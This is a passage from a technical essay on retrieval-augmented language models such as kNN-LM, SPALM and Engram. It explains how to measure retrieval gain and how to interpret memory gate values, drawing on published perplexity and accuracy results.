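The 6 percent limit applies only to copying the first neighbour. SPALM uses four neighbours, and because it mixes in memory before the softmax, a near match such as "Monday" can also raise the probability of "Friday". The count also doesn't measure confidence, so if memory raises the target's probability from 0.4 to 0.8, the position probably stays in the same cell of the table.

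### Retrieval gain

Retrieval gain measures the change in probability directly. It is the log-probability of the target token with memory minus its log-probability without memory:

$$G_t=\ln p_{\text{with}}(x_{t+1}\mid x_{\le t})-\ln p_{\text{without}}(x_{t+1}\mid x_{\le t}).$$

A gain of 0.69 means that memory doubled the target's probability, and a negative gain means that memory misled the model. The average gain over a text follows from the two perplexities:

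$$\overline{G}=\ln\frac{\text{perplexity without memory}}{\text{perplexity with memory}}.$$

The drop from 18.65 to 16.12 that Khandelwal and colleagues reported for kNN-LM is therefore an average gain of 0.146.

For kNN-LM, the gain at a single position has a simple form:

$$G_t=\ln\left(1-\lambda+\lambda\,\frac{p_{\text{kNN}}(x_{t+1})}{p_{\text{LM}}(x_{t+1})}\right).$$

The gain is positive exactly when the neighbours give the target more probability than the base model does. Changing $\lambda$ affects the size of the gain but not its sign. The gain is lowest when no neighbour has the target token, in which case it is $\ln(1-\lambda)$, or $-0.29$ with $\lambda=0.25$. It has no upper limit, because the ratio keeps growing as $p_{\text{LM}}$ gets smaller. In the rugby example, where the neighbours gave "development" a probability of 0.998 and the base model gave it 0.124, the gain is 1.02.

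Because of this asymmetry, a few large gains can outweigh many small losses. *KNN-LM Does Not Improve Open-ended Text Generation* (2023) reports that on WikiText-103, retrieval raised the probability of only 42 percent of the target tokens and lowered it for the rest, yet perplexity fell. Reports of an average gain should therefore include the share of tokens that gained, because a reader who sees only the average will probably assume that retrieval helped with most of them.

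### Two ways to leave the memory out

kNN-LM has a ready-made baseline without memory, because setting $\lambda$ to zero gives back the base model, which was trained without a memory. SPALM has no such baseline, but there are two reasonable substitutes.

One way to measure the gain from retrieval is to run the same trained model with its memory off, by fixing the gate so that only the local state enters the prediction. Every parameter stays the same, so the gain shows how much this model's prediction depends on memory. But SPALM was trained with memory present, so the rest of the model may predict less well than it would have if trained alone. Part of a large gain could come from that weakness.

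The other baseline is a model of the same size trained without a datastore. Comparing SPALM with this model is a fairer test of whether adding memory is worthwhile, but it is less informative about individual words. Two separately trained networks differ in all their parameters, so their predictions for some words would differ even if neither had a memory. A useful control is to train two models without memory from different random starting points and count how often their predictions differ by a given margin. Differences of that size between SPALM and its baseline mean little unless they are more common than those between the two control models.

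The gain for the same word can differ greatly between the two baselines. Suppose SPALM gives a surname a probability of 0.6, the same model with memory off gives it 0.1, and a separately trained model without memory gives it 0.55. The gain is 1.79 against the first baseline and 0.09 against the second. SPALM would have relied heavily on its memory, even though a model without one had learned the name nearly as well. The memory-off baseline is the relevant one for explaining SPALM's prediction. To support a claim that retrieval makes language models more accurate, it is better to compare against the separately trained model.

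### SPALM compared with models that have no datastore

Yogatama and colleagues looked for words that SPALM predicted better than separately trained baselines did. They compared three models on news text: a plain transformer, a transformer-XL with a cache of earlier text, and SPALM, which has both the cache and the datastore. They marked a word green if transformer-XL and SPALM both gave it a probability more than 0.1 above the plain transformer's, and blue if SPALM's probability was more than 0.1 above transformer-XL's. Green therefore suggests that the cache helped, and blue suggests that the datastore helped.

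SPALM tended to do better at completing common phrases, such as "pulled their advertising from", and names that appear in the training text, such as "Jo Swinson" and "Boeing 787-9 Dreamliner". Its advantage was clearest when a name first appeared and was missing from the extended context (the earlier text in the cache). This makes sense because transformer-XL can find a name in its cache after the first mention.

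Transformer-XL sometimes did better than SPALM, usually when the word being predicted had already appeared in the extended context. SPALM has that context too, but Yogatama and colleagues explain that long-term memory smooths its prediction, so Transformer-XL gives the repeated word a higher probability.

These observations come from a search for large differences and are illustrated with three short passages. The pattern is plausible, but Yogatama and colleagues write that consistent patterns were hard to find, and they don't count how often each case occurs.

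The margin of 0.1 can also miss large gains on improbable words. If a word's probability rises from 0.001 to 0.05, it becomes fifty times more probable, a retrieval gain of 3.9, but it wouldn't be coloured. A rise from 0.85 to 0.95 just reaches the margin, although the gain is only 0.11. A threshold set in retrieval gain would be better for repeating the comparison on rare names.

On the same dataset, the benefit also depends on when the text was written. The training articles are from January to October, the development articles from November and the test articles from December. The gains below are calculated from perplexities, with transformer-XL as the baseline.

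| Model | November perplexity | December perplexity | November gain | December gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer-XL | 15.6 | 15.5 | – | – |
| kNN-LM | 13.1 | 15.2 | 0.17 | 0.02 |
| SPALM | 13.0 | 14.0 | 0.18 | 0.10 |

kNN-LM lost almost all of its advantage within a month. Yogatama and colleagues attribute this to its fixed memory weight, which they tuned on the November articles. That is probably part of the reason, but SPALM has no such weight to tune and its gain fell by almost half. A likely further cause is that the stored articles became less useful as the news moved on. Transformer-XL did about equally well in both months, so the December text wasn't simply harder.

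### Similar contexts and near copies

Between 2022 and 2025, several groups measured where kNN-LM does better or worse than its base model. They used base models with at most 8 billion parameters and didn't study gated tables like Engram's, so their results cover only one earlier design. The results are still useful here because they are the most detailed measurements of retrieval gain for models with readable neighbours.

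Drozdov and colleagues tested whether retrieval helps more when the stored context closely matches the current one. They sorted positions in the WikiText-103 validation text by distance to the nearest neighbour, divided them into 20 equal groups, and compared perplexity with and without retrieval in each group. kNN-LM helped most in the groups with the closest neighbours. Sorting by word overlap between the contexts, which doesn't use the model's vectors, gave a similar result.

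To test how much of the benefit depends on near copies, they removed each overlap of eight or more words, along with a window of 200 tokens around it. They did this for WikiText-103 and for PG-19, a collection of books.

| Test text | Base model | kNN-LM, full datastore | kNN-LM, overlaps removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| WikiText-103 | 18.65 | 16.12 | 18.05 |
| PG-19 | 50.95 | 43.93 | 44.97 |

On WikiText-103 the average gain falls by more than three quarters, from 0.146 to 0.033. On the books it falls only from 0.148 to 0.125. Books repeat each other less than Wikipedia articles do, and retrieval evidently helped there for some reason other than long shared passages. Both datastores came from the base model's training text, so it had already trained on the near copies. On WikiText-103 it still predicted much better when it could look them up.

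These results led Drozdov and colleagues to replace the fixed $\lambda$ with one that depends on the distance to the nearest neighbour. They split the distances into 32 ranges and tuned a separate weight for each on the validation text, so closer matches can get more weight. This lowered test perplexity on WikiText-103 from 16.12 to 15.50. SPALM's gate can't make this adjustment because it doesn't take the search results as input.

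The adjustment helped much less without near copies. With the overlapping passages removed, switching from the fixed weight to the variable one lowered perplexity on WikiText-103 from 18.05 to 18.03. On PG-19 with the full datastore, the switch lowered it from 43.93 to 43.58. Distance is therefore a good sign of a useful neighbour when the datastore contains near copies, and a weaker one otherwise.

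### Rare words

Retrieval helped GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion parameters, less on text with more rare tokens. Nishida and colleagues tested it on their version of WikiText-103, which has more rare tokens in the test text. Retrieval lowered perplexity there from 17.30 to 15.68, compared with a drop from 14.37 to 10.74 on the original test text. People often expect retrieval to help most with rare words, since a datastore can keep a single example that a network might not learn.

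They grouped the target tokens by their number of datastore entries. In each group they compared the average probability from the neighbours with the average probability from the base model. For tokens with fewer than about 100,000 entries, the neighbours gave the target less probability than the base model did. The gap was especially large below 1,000 entries. These are four of their examples, each averaged over the places where the token is the target:

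| Target token | Datastore entries | Probability from neighbours | Probability from base model | Positions with the target among the neighbours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| intoxicated | 5 | 0.137 | 0.518 | 60% |
| FreeBSD | 6 | 0.029 | 0.320 | 52% |
| recommendation | 966 | 0.016 | 0.309 | 57% |
| song | 67,141 | 0.525 | 0.421 | 99% |

This is partly because the search often misses rare targets, which then get a probability of zero from the neighbours. Retrieving more neighbours finds the target more often but also brings in more wrong tokens, which reduce the target's share of the probability. For rare tokens, the neighbours gave the target a lower probability than the base model did, for every number of neighbours that Nishida and colleagues tried.

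Compressing the stored vectors also seems to contribute, since it distorts rare tokens more. However, the correlation between a token's compression error and its average improvement was $-0.20$, so compression can explain only a small part of the difference.

Nishida and colleagues conclude that kNN-LM makes predictions worse for rare tokens. Their measurements support this for average probability, but the average retrieval gain can be positive even when average probability falls. Suppose a rare word is the target twice. At one position the base model gives it probability 0.9 and the neighbours give it 0. At the other the base model gives it 0.001 and the neighbours give it 0.5. With $\lambda=0.25$, retrieval lowers the word's average probability from 0.45 to 0.40, but the gains are $-0.29$ and 4.83, which average to 2.27. They acknowledge that their averages don't correspond exactly to perplexity,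 but expect similar trends. Computing the average gain separately for rare tokens would settle whether the trends match.

The answer could depend on the measure. Drozdov and colleagues grouped words by part of speech and compared perplexity, which does reflect average gain. Retrieval helped every group, and it helped most with the six that were hardest for the base model: adjectives, adverbs, nouns, numbers, proper nouns and verbs. For adjectives, perplexity fell 16 percent from 105. These six groups contain most of the rare words but also many common ones, so the result doesn't refute Nishida and colleagues.

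### Questions that need reasoning

Geng, Zhao and Rush (2025), in *Great Memory, Shallow Reasoning*, tested whether better perplexity leads to better answers. They added kNN-LM retrieval to three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, using a datastore of 610 million tokens, mostly from news and Wikipedia. They chose the settings that gave the lowest perplexity on Wikipedia text and kept them for every task. The memory weight was 0.2 for Llama-2 and 0.1 for the other two models.

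Perplexity on Wikipedia text improved for all three, for example from 10.63 to 9.74 for Llama-2, but the task scores were mixed. Each cell below shows the score without retrieval, then with it.

| Task | Llama-2-7B | Llama-3-8B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment of customer reviews | 74.6 → 77.0 | 79.1 → 80.5 | 81.9 → 82.2 |
| Factual questions (Natural Questions) | 23.2 → 22.5 | 23.6 → 24.0 | 20.6 → 20.6 |
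| Questions that combine facts (HotpotQA) | 22.7 → 22.5 | 25.1 → 24.5 | 21.0 → 20.8 |
| Science exam questions (ARC-Challenge) | 41.8 → 38.3 | 44.9 → 43.9 | 46.4 → 46.2 |
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 14.8 → 12.1 | 45.7 → 44.3 | 36.3 → 36.5 |

Retrieval helped with sentiment and usually hurt slightly on tasks that need knowledge or reasoning. Most of the differences were small, as expected from such low memory weights, but Geng and colleagues found the difference across the reasoning tasks as a whole statistically significant. They also tuned the memory weight $\lambda$ on three of the question sets to make the correct answers as probable as possible. The best value was close to zero each time, compared with 0.09 to 0.22 for three sentiment datasets.

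To test whether the search had failed to find the answers, Geng and colleagues built datastores that included the test examples, so that the correct answer was always among the neighbours. The baseline scores match Llama-3's.

| Question set | Perplexity without retrieval | Perplexity with the answer retrieved | Score without retrieval | Score with the answer retrieved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenbookQA | 255.8 | 9.4 | 55.8 | 95.6 |
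| Natural Questions | 112.6 | 8.9 | 23.6 | 46.4 |
| HotpotQA | 158.3 | 8.2 | 25.1 | 49.9 |

Better retrieval helps a lot, but kNN-LM still missed about half of the possible score on two of the three question sets. Geng and colleagues conclude that failed retrieval can't fully explain the poor results on reasoning tasks, and that kNN-LM is limited even with perfect retrieval.

That limit may partly come from the memory weight. Suppose $\lambda$ is 0.1, the value used for Llama-3 in the main tests, and every neighbour carries the correct token while the base model gives it no probability. The mixture then gives the correct token a probability of 0.1. A wrong token gets 0.9 times its base-model probability, so it outranks the correct token if the base model gave it more than about 0.11. If the special datastores kept the same weight, a wrong token could therefore rank first even when every neighbour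 was correct. A test with a much higher $\lambda$ would show how much of the shortfall is due to reasoning and how much to the weight.

### Text that the model writes itself

All the gains so far were measured on text that a person wrote, where the target token is known. When a model continues a prompt, it chooses each token and then reads its own choice as context for the next one. *KNN-LM Does Not Improve Open-ended Text Generation* tested whether retrieval also helps in this setting. Retrieval lowered perplexity but didn't improve the continuations on automatic measures such as MAUVE, which compares generated text statistically with human text. Human readers split 51 to 49 between text generated with retrieval and without it. TRIME, a related model that uses its memory during training, didn't improve generation either.

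Retrieval improves the predictions for 42 percent of tokens and worsens them for 58 percent, which helps to explain this. Large gains on a minority of tokens can improve perplexity overall, but a reader sees every token. Plain sampling from the kNN-LM mixture is equivalent to drawing each token from the neighbours' distribution with probability $\lambda$ and from the base model otherwise. With $\lambda=0.25$, about 25 tokens in a 100-token passage come from the neighbours' distribution, including at positions where the neighbours are poor. A bad choice stays in the context and can affect everything that follows.

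The neighbours' distribution also becomes less concentrated on one token as the generated text gets longer. The study measured this with entropy, which is low when one token has most of the probability and rises as more tokens share it. A plausible reason is that the model's own text drifts away from anything in the datastore, so the search finds fewer close contexts. A match rate measured on human text may therefore overestimate the rate for text that the model writes itself.

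### How to recognise a misleading retrieval

If the target is known, a negative retrieval gain directly identifies a misleading retrieval. During generation there is no target, so an inspector must rely on warning signs in the log. The easiest signs to check are a nearest neighbour that is unusually far away and weights spread thinly over many tokens. Raw distances depend on the model and the key vectors, so comparing them with distances at a sample of positions from the same model is better. For example, the inspector could flag a position if its nearest-neighbour distance falls in the top fifth of the sample.

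Close neighbours can also mislead, and then the source contexts are the best place to look. Geng and colleagues give the example of a question about the UK's largest supermarket chain. The base model correctly answers "Tesco". One retrieved context ends in "Supermarket giant", followed by "Asda", and kNN-LM answers "Asda". That context fits the type of answer but contains nothing about which chain is the largest. To check for this, an inspector can underline the words in the question that rule out wrong answers, such as "largest", and see whether any source context contains equivalent information.

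A related sign is a common name that completes the beginning of a different one. One question asks whether Annie Morton or Terry Richardson is older. Two of the three retrieved contexts shown end in "Terry" and continue with "Gilliam", and kNN-LM answers "Terry Gilliam", who isn't in the question. The answer to another question, about a four-engine bomber from 1938, is B-17, but two of the three neighbours shown continue "B-" with "25". When neighbours agree like this, it helps to check how often the same continuation follows the last word or two in the datastore. If "Gilliam" is the usual word after "Terry", several neighbours agreeing on it are hardly better evidence than one.

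Disagreement between the neighbours and the base model deserves attention in two situations. The first is when the base model prefers a word that appeared earlier in the document and the neighbours suggest something else, which resembles the cases where transformer-XL did better than SPALM. The second is when the base model's preferred word has only a few datastore entries. The search often misses such words, so the word's absence from the neighbours is weak evidence against it.

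A model can answer correctly even when the retrieved passages are irrelevant. Geng and colleagues had Llama-2 classify the sentiment of a film description that begins "humorous, artsy, and even cute". The model alone wrongly predicted "negative". With a datastore of mathematics textbooks, it predicted "positive", and the neighbours shown were "different", "positive" and "good", from passages about terminology, the coding of film data and the Intermediate Value Theorem. They call the success coincidental. The retrieval gain for the correct answer would be positive here, even though none of the source contexts is related to the film description.

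Before relying on any of these signs, an inspector can test them on human text with known targets by comparing the share of negative gains at flagged positions with the share at all positions. For kNN-LM on WikiText-103, the overall share is already 58 percent, so a sign is almost useless if 60 percent of the gains at the positions it flags are negative, even though it would be right more often than not.

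## Reading the gate and knowing what its number means

A log of neighbours shows what a model retrieved, but not how heavily the model relied on it. The gate has a value at every token, usually between 0 and 1, which a program can display as a shade of colour over the text. But the same value can go with heavy use of memory in one model and almost none in another. In most designs, a gate of 0.8 does not mean 80 percent memory, though most people would read it that way.

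### What the number measures in each design

kNN-LM's memory weight comes from a search over a few candidates. For their own version of the model, Yogatama and colleagues tried 0.05, 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4 on the WikiText-103 development set and kept the best. The result is one constant for the whole dataset, so it gives no information about a single token.

The gates in Memorizing Transformers, a 2022 design by Wu and colleagues, don't vary with the text either. The model attends to stored representations of earlier tokens as well as to its ordinary context. Each attention head (one of several attention calculations run in parallel in a layer) has a gate that mixes the two results. The gate's value is learned in training and then stays fixed. A plot of these gates can show which heads rely on memory, but it would look the same for every token.

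SPALM calculates a gate from the local state at every token and uses it to mix that state with the memory vector, with weights that sum to 1. A gate of 0.5 weights the two equally but doesn't guarantee them equal influence. If the local state's norm is five times the memory vector's, the local state still dominates the mixture.

Mixing also weakens the local prediction. Suppose the local state scores one word 4 points above the only other candidate, which gives that word a probability of 98 percent. If the gate is 0.5 and the retrieved tokens score both words equally, the gap shrinks to 2 points and the probability drops to 88 percent. This may be part of the smoothing that Yogatama and colleagues noticed in cases where transformer-XL predicted repeated words better than SPALM did.

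Engram adds its gated memory to the full hidden state, so raising the gate $\alpha$ from 0.1 to 0.5 makes the addition five times as large without reducing the hidden state. The gate is the sigmoid of a match score between the hidden state and the memory's key. Because the sigmoid of zero is 0.5, a gate of 0.5 means that the two vectors don't match at all, and a smaller gate means that they point in opposing directions.

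Two other designs from 2026 add memory to the hidden state but calculate the gate differently. *TransMem* (Lei, Liu and colleagues, 2026) attaches a small module to an already trained language model. While the model answers a question about a long text, the module takes a few hidden states from that text, turns them into a correction, and adds it to the current hidden state in each of the last four layers. The memory is the current text, not a datastore. The gate has one value per dimension, each between 0 and 2, and a value of 1 leaves the correction unscaled.

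The other design is Metis-1.6, a pair of models that a single researcher built with an Engram-style table. As Vollmer (2026), in *Think Twice*, describes it, the gate is

$$g=\sigma\!\left(\frac{h^{\top}v}{\sqrt d}+b\right),$$

where $v$ is a learned vector and $b$ a learned bias. Neither depends on the rows that the lookup returned, so this gate can't react to a bad row. A strongly negative bias can also hold it near zero for almost any text.

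| Design | Does the gate vary by token? | Does it depend on what the lookup returned? | What happens to the local part as memory weight rises? |
|---|---|---|---|
| kNN-LM | no, one constant | no | its share falls |
| Memorizing Transformers | no, one constant per head | no | its share falls |
| SPALM | yes | no | its share falls |
| Engram | yes | yes | it stays whole |
| Metis-1.6 | yes | no | it stays whole |
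| TransMem | yes, with one value per dimension | yes | it stays whole |

### SPALM's histograms and heatmaps

Yogatama and colleagues plotted histograms of SPALM's gate values on two development sets. On enwik8, a character-level dataset, the values cluster around 1, which means the memory weight is near 0. On WMT news, the values are less concentrated around 1. Yogatama and colleagues conclude that the model relies mostly on local context for characters and uses long-term memory more for news.

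The model uses memory less on enwik8 than on WMT, even though the first neighbour is right more often on enwik8 (70 percent of the time, against 44 percent). The gain from retrieval fits the gate weights better. SPALM improves on transformer-XL by 0.01 bits per character on the enwik8 test text, which is about 0.04 nats for a six-character word, and by 0.10 nats per token on the December news. Two datasets are weak evidence, but they suggest that the gate reflects how much memory adds to the local prediction more than how often the neighbours are correct.

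The enwik8 histogram also helps explain why kNN-LM did slightly worse on that dataset than the same model without a datastore. If the search for kNN-LM's fixed weight covered the same five candidates as on WikiText-103, the smallest was 0.05. That may have been too high for text where SPALM's gate mostly gives memory very little weight.

The printed formula gives one gate value per position, but the plots show many and are labelled $z$, the symbol for the mixed state. The plots probably show the gate, because their colour scale runs from 0 to 1. That range suits the output of a sigmoid but not the mixed state, whose elements can be negative or larger than 1. The model sizes don't settle whether the gate has one value or many per position. Yogatama and colleagues list SPALM and transformer-XL at 142 million parameters each on WikiText-103, and a 512-by-512 gate matrix would add only 0.26 million,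 too few to see after rounding.

The heatmaps show the gate for short stretches of text, with a row for each token and a column for each dimension. Red marks values near 0, where memory enters, and blue marks values near 1. The news heatmap has vertical red lines, where a few dimensions stay near 0 across many tokens. Yogatama and colleagues read these as dimensions that the model reserves for memory. The enwik8 heatmap has more horizontal red bands, for example at the characters of "Egypt", and is closer to blue for other characters.

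Only the horizontal bands carry information about a particular token. A dimension that is always red acts like a constant, and a histogram can't distinguish it from one that varies between tokens. Suppose 100 of the 512 dimensions were always 0 and the other 412 always 1. The histogram would have values at both ends, and the average memory weight would be 0.20, but every token would have the same gate. The wider spread on WMT is consistent with more use of memory, but doesn't show that the model adjusts that use from word to word.

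To find what is specific to a token, a person can average each dimension of the gate over a large sample and subtract that average from the token's values. If the results are clearly below zero at "Egypt", the gate gave memory more weight than usual there.

Yogatama and colleagues warn against drawing conclusions about how the model works from these heatmaps, which show only a small subset of the dimensions. They add that the full vector contains more patterns of both kinds on both datasets. The "Egypt" example also covers only one word. Because the gate depends on the local state alone, a red band at "Egypt" shows that training made the gate open in similar local states, not that the neighbours were good.

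### Comparing a fixed weight with a learned gate

SPALM had lower perplexity than kNN-LM on the December news (14.0 against 15.2) but slightly higher perplexity on the WikiText-103 test set (18.8 against 18.5). Yogatama and colleagues take the December result as support for a weight that changes with the token, but the two models also differ in how they are trained and in how they mix and weight their neighbours.

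Another result on WikiText-103 suggests that SPALM's gate left useful information unused. Yogatama and colleagues mixed SPALM's final prediction with kNN-LM's distribution over the same four neighbours, which lowered test perplexity from 18.8 to 18.0. A gate near 1 at some position therefore doesn't prove that the neighbours contained no useful information. The same mixing brought no improvement on WMT or enwik8.

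A cleaner comparison changes only the gate. Lei and colleagues trained TransMem once with the gate fixed at 1 and once with a learned gate, then tested both on LoCoMo, a set of questions about long conversations. The F1 score, which measures word overlap with the reference answer, was 53.09 with the fixed gate and 54.11 with the learned one. (The text gives the improvement as 0.46 points, but the table shows 1.02.) Each score comes from a single random seed, so the difference could partly be noise.

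Even if the improvement is real, it may not come from adjusting to individual tokens. These are the average gate values in the four layers that have a module:

| Layer | HotpotQA | LoCoMo |
|---|---|---|
| 32 | 1.618 | 1.472 |
| 33 | 1.332 | 1.298 |
| 34 | 0.975 | 0.996 |
| 35 | 0.610 | 0.599 |

The module was trained only on HotpotQA, but the gate averages follow the same downward pattern on LoCoMo. Lei and colleagues conclude that the gate learned a layer-by-layer schedule of corrections rather than a switch that depends on the dataset.

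In Lei and colleagues' summary statistics, the gate has a standard deviation of 0.384 over all layers and answer positions. The four HotpotQA layer averages alone have a standard deviation of 0.379. If both figures describe the same kind of sample, differences between layers account for about 97 percent of the variance, and differences between tokens account for very little. Four constants, one per layer, might then work as well as the learned gate. Lei and colleagues compared the gate only with a constant of 1 in every layer, so their result doesn't rule this out.

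A high average gate isn't a sign of a good memory either. When Lei and colleagues trained the module on a much smaller mixture of data that included LoCoMo itself, the average gate rose from 1.137 to 1.561, but the LoCoMo score fell from 54.11 to 50.68, which they suspect was due to overfitting. With modules in the last eight layers instead of four, the average gate was only 0.605, but the LoCoMo score was still 53.27.

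### Engram's heatmaps

Cheng and colleagues printed Engram's gate values as shades of red over English and Chinese sentences. The strongest shades fall where a name or set phrase ends, as in "Alexander the Great", "the Milky Way", "By the way" and "Princess of Wales". In the Chinese sentences, they fall on phrases such as "Four Great Inventions" and the name of the historical figure Zhang Zhongjing. Cheng and colleagues take this as confirmation that the module identifies fixed local patterns, so the rest of the network doesn't have to memorise them.

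When Engram's gate opens at "Wales", that word is already in the input, so the added vector can't have helped to predict it. The vector can only affect the tokens that follow, perhaps by making clear who the sentence is about. SPALM's gate after "Elizabeth", however, applies directly to the prediction of "Warren". Reading an Engram heatmap in the same way would wrongly credit the memory with predicting the shaded word.

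The gate also can't show which part of the lookup fitted the context. One gate value covers all sixteen rows, so a large value at "Wales" could mean that either the rows for "of Wales" or those for "Princess of Wales" were useful.

The 27-billion-parameter model has eight gates per token, and not all of them have an interpretable pattern. To their credit, Cheng and colleagues state in a footnote that they chose the values "most strongly correlated with semantic pattern matching". This selection weakens the heatmap as evidence, because they chose the values for the same pattern that the heatmap displays.

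Choosing which gate to display can make a chance pattern look meaningful. Suppose a gate with no real connection to phrases has a 10 percent chance of seeming to follow them in a few short samples. With eight independent gates of this kind, the chance that at least one does is $1-0.9^8$, or about 57 percent. Engram's gates aren't independent, and the printed pattern looks too regular to be pure luck. But the heatmap can't show whether the pattern is typical of the module or belongs to only one of the eight gates. Picking a gate on one set of sentences and displaying it on another would remove most of the problem.

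### Small gates in released models

Chen and colleagues recorded the gates in two released models, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash and Qwen3.8-Flash-Next. Part of their data comes from PopQA, a set of questions mostly about little-known people and works, including one that asks who wrote *The Pianoplayers*. In one of DeepSeek's four streams, the gate for this question is lowest at "The" (0.035) and highest on the three tokens that make up "Pianoplayers" (0.20 to 0.26).

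All of these gates are below 0.5, but the model still uses its memory. Replacing every row of DeepSeek's tables with zeros lowers its PopQA accuracy by 36.8 points, from 52.4 percent. Using 0.5 as the line between open and closed would therefore be misleading. A gate of 0.25 is large for this model, which can be seen only by comparing it with the model's other gates.

The gate values would also look very different under Engram's original formula, which lacks DeepSeek's signed square root. In DeepSeek's version, a gate of 0.035 corresponds to a match score of about $-11$, and a gate of 0.257 to a score of about $-1.1$. The original formula would turn these scores into gates of 0.00002 and 0.24. The largest gate in the question is about seven times the smallest with DeepSeek's formula, but it would be almost 15,000 times the smallest if the original formula were applied to the same scores.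 A model trained with the original formula would learn different scores, so these figures don't predict its gates.

Rare sequences tend to get larger gates, as in the *Pianoplayers* example. In a sample of 115 million tokens, the two-token rows that the model reads at "The" came up about half a million times, and those it reads at "Pianoplayers" at most 15 times. Chen and colleagues measured the rank correlation between the gate and this count for different layers, sequence lengths and kinds of text. It was always negative, but it ranged from $-0.63$ to $-0.02$, and a value of $-0.02$ means practically no relation. They also point out that a small model in *A Collision-Free Hot-Tier Extension* gave larger gates to frequent sequences, though this preference weakened during training. A link between gates and rarity in one model therefore may not hold in another.

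The gate for a given sequence also changes with its context. Chen and colleagues measure gate energy, the sum of the squared gates over the four streams. For "a good" at layer 15, it is 0.0456 in "key to a good holiday" and 0.0008 in "there is a good and clear reason". If all four gates changed by the same factor, each would be about 7.5 times as large in the first phrase.

Context affects the gate more in the later layer. For a typical row in a set of reading-comprehension passages, the 90th-percentile gate energy was 4.3 times the 10th-percentile value at layer 15, compared with 2.0 times at layer 2. Cheng and colleagues, in their work on the original Engram, suggest a likely reason, which is that early hidden states have gathered little context through attention, so an early gate is less precise. An early gate may therefore mostly reflect which sequence the model has just read, while a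 later gate may reflect more of the surrounding text.

### The gated update can be large when the gate is small

An Engram-style model receives the gate multiplied by a vector, so the vector's length matters as much as the gate. Chen and colleagues measured this for the two-token rows at DeepSeek's layer 2. Rows with more than 1,000 occurrences in their sample made up 32 percent of the lookups. Their share fell to 11 percent when each lookup was weighted by its gate energy, and to 3.8 percent when the rows' lengths were also included, because frequent rows are also shorter. Gates alone therefore make these rows look about three times as important as they do when length is included.

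Vollmer reports both numbers for Metis-1.6, whose models run their whole stack of layers twice for every token. The larger model, Logos, has 10 billion parameters, plus 1.8 billion for the memory. The table shows its values before fine-tuning. The last column is the update divided by the gate, a rough estimate of the memory vector's length before gating, relative to the hidden state's.

| Layer and pass | Average gate | Update as a share of the hidden state's length | Estimated length of the ungated memory vector |
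|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 2, first pass | 0.0004 | 0.26% | 6.5 times the hidden state |
| Layer 2, second pass | 0.0031 | 0.21% | 0.7 times |
| Layer 5, first pass | 0.0001 | 0.12% | 12 times |
| Layer 5, second pass | 0.0021 | 0.15% | 0.7 times |

At layer 2, the gate is almost eight times as large on the second pass as on the first, but the update is slightly smaller relative to the hidden state. The model adds the same memory vector on both passes, so the hidden state probably grew about tenfold in between. On the first pass, a gate of 0.5 would have added a vector about three times as long as the hidden state, which is far from an even mixture.

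In this case the gates were tiny, and the memory hardly mattered on average. Vollmer deleted the memory from the released version of Logos and measured the loss, which is the average negative log-probability of the target tokens, on 44,684 tokens. The loss fell by 0.0006, so the model was very slightly better without its memory. But the model's most probable token changed at 2.35 percent of positions, or about 1,050. Some of these may have been near ties that any small disturbance would flip. Still, explanations are about individual predictions, which can change even when the average loss barely does.

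Vollmer suggests that the gates closed because earlier layers already combined neighbouring tokens, which made the lookup redundant, and because hash collisions made it noisy. Neither explanation has been tested separately. The form of the gate may also have contributed. Because the gate doesn't depend on the retrieved rows, it can't let in a good row and block a bad one in the same kind of context, so closing almost completely may have been the only way to keep the noise out. Vollmer also discovered that the training program had not used the intended optimizer (the method that adjusts the parameters) at any point in pretraining, and treats every conclusion about the architecture as conditional on that.

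### Whether gates open where memory helps

The best evidence from a released model comes from an experiment on storage. Chen and colleagues wanted to shrink DeepSeek's tables by storing each row coarsely, at about one bit per number, and reading a more precise version only for some lookups. PopQA accuracy was 48.5 percent with coarse rows for every lookup and 51.5 percent with the more precise version for every lookup. They then used the more precise version for only 41 percent of lookups and compared ways of choosing them.

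| How the lookups were chosen | PopQA accuracy |
|---|---|
| By the current gate and the row's length | 51.4% |
| By the row's usual gate and its length | 50.2% |
| At random | 49.8% |
| By how often the row occurs | 49.5% |

Using the gate to choose which lookups read the second level recovered almost all of the improvement from reading it for every lookup. If gates were unrelated to where the stored facts matter, this should have done no better than choosing at random. The current gate also did better than the row's usual gate, so the gate's changes from one context to another are informative.

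This result only partly answers the question. The ranking used the row's length and a fixed factor for each table as well as the gate. On TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions, DeepSeek did equally well when the lookups were random, because coarse rows didn't lower accuracy there. Because the experiment measures accuracy over thousands of questions, it supports the claim that large gates tend to mark lookups whose content matters, but it doesn't show that memory improved the prediction after any particular token.

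A direct test would compare the gate with retrieval gain token by token. This is simple for SPALM, because the gate at each position belongs to the prediction of the next token. For Engram, the test would need to measure the gain on tokens after the gate opens, possibly many words later, because attention can carry the added information forward. Comparing the gate at "Wales" with the model's success in predicting "Wales" would show no relationship even if the memory were very useful.

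Han, He and colleagues (2026), in *From Lookups to Lessons*, built a gate solely to apply memory where it helps. Their system, ResMem, trains a network to add a correction to the base model's output scores. The network learns from a copy of the base model that can read retrieved passages, so it needs no search when it runs. Normally the correction has the same strength at every token. In the gating experiment, a small classifier switched it on or off at each token, using 22 measurements such as how confident the base model was and how much the correction changed the scores.

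Across 38,627 questions, the correction changed the model's most probable token at 19,254 of 463,520 steps. The gate accepted 10,614 of these changes and blocked 8,640, or 45 percent. The gate altered only 190 answers, improving 113 and worsening 77. The share of exactly correct answers rose by 0.07 points, with a 95 percent interval from $-0.06$ to 0.19, and the average F1 score fell by 0.02. A heatmap of the gate's decisions would look very selective despite this small effect on the answers.

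In a separate count with one fixed strength for all questions, ResMem corrected 704 of the base model's wrong answers and made 381 right answers wrong. A perfect gate would have prevented those 381 errors, raising accuracy by about one percentage point. The learned gate achieved less than a tenth of that gain. One reason may be that Han and colleagues fitted it on only 264 questions. Another may be that it relies on measures of how confident the two predictions are, and a confident prediction can still be wrong.

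A blocked change in ResMem is therefore poor evidence that the memory was about to cause an error, even though the gate was built to detect such errors. Engram's and SPALM's gates are trained with the rest of the network to reduce the loss over the whole training text, so there is even less reason to assume that an open gate means the retrieval was helpful.

### A checklist for reading a gate

These checks take little time once the gates are in the log.

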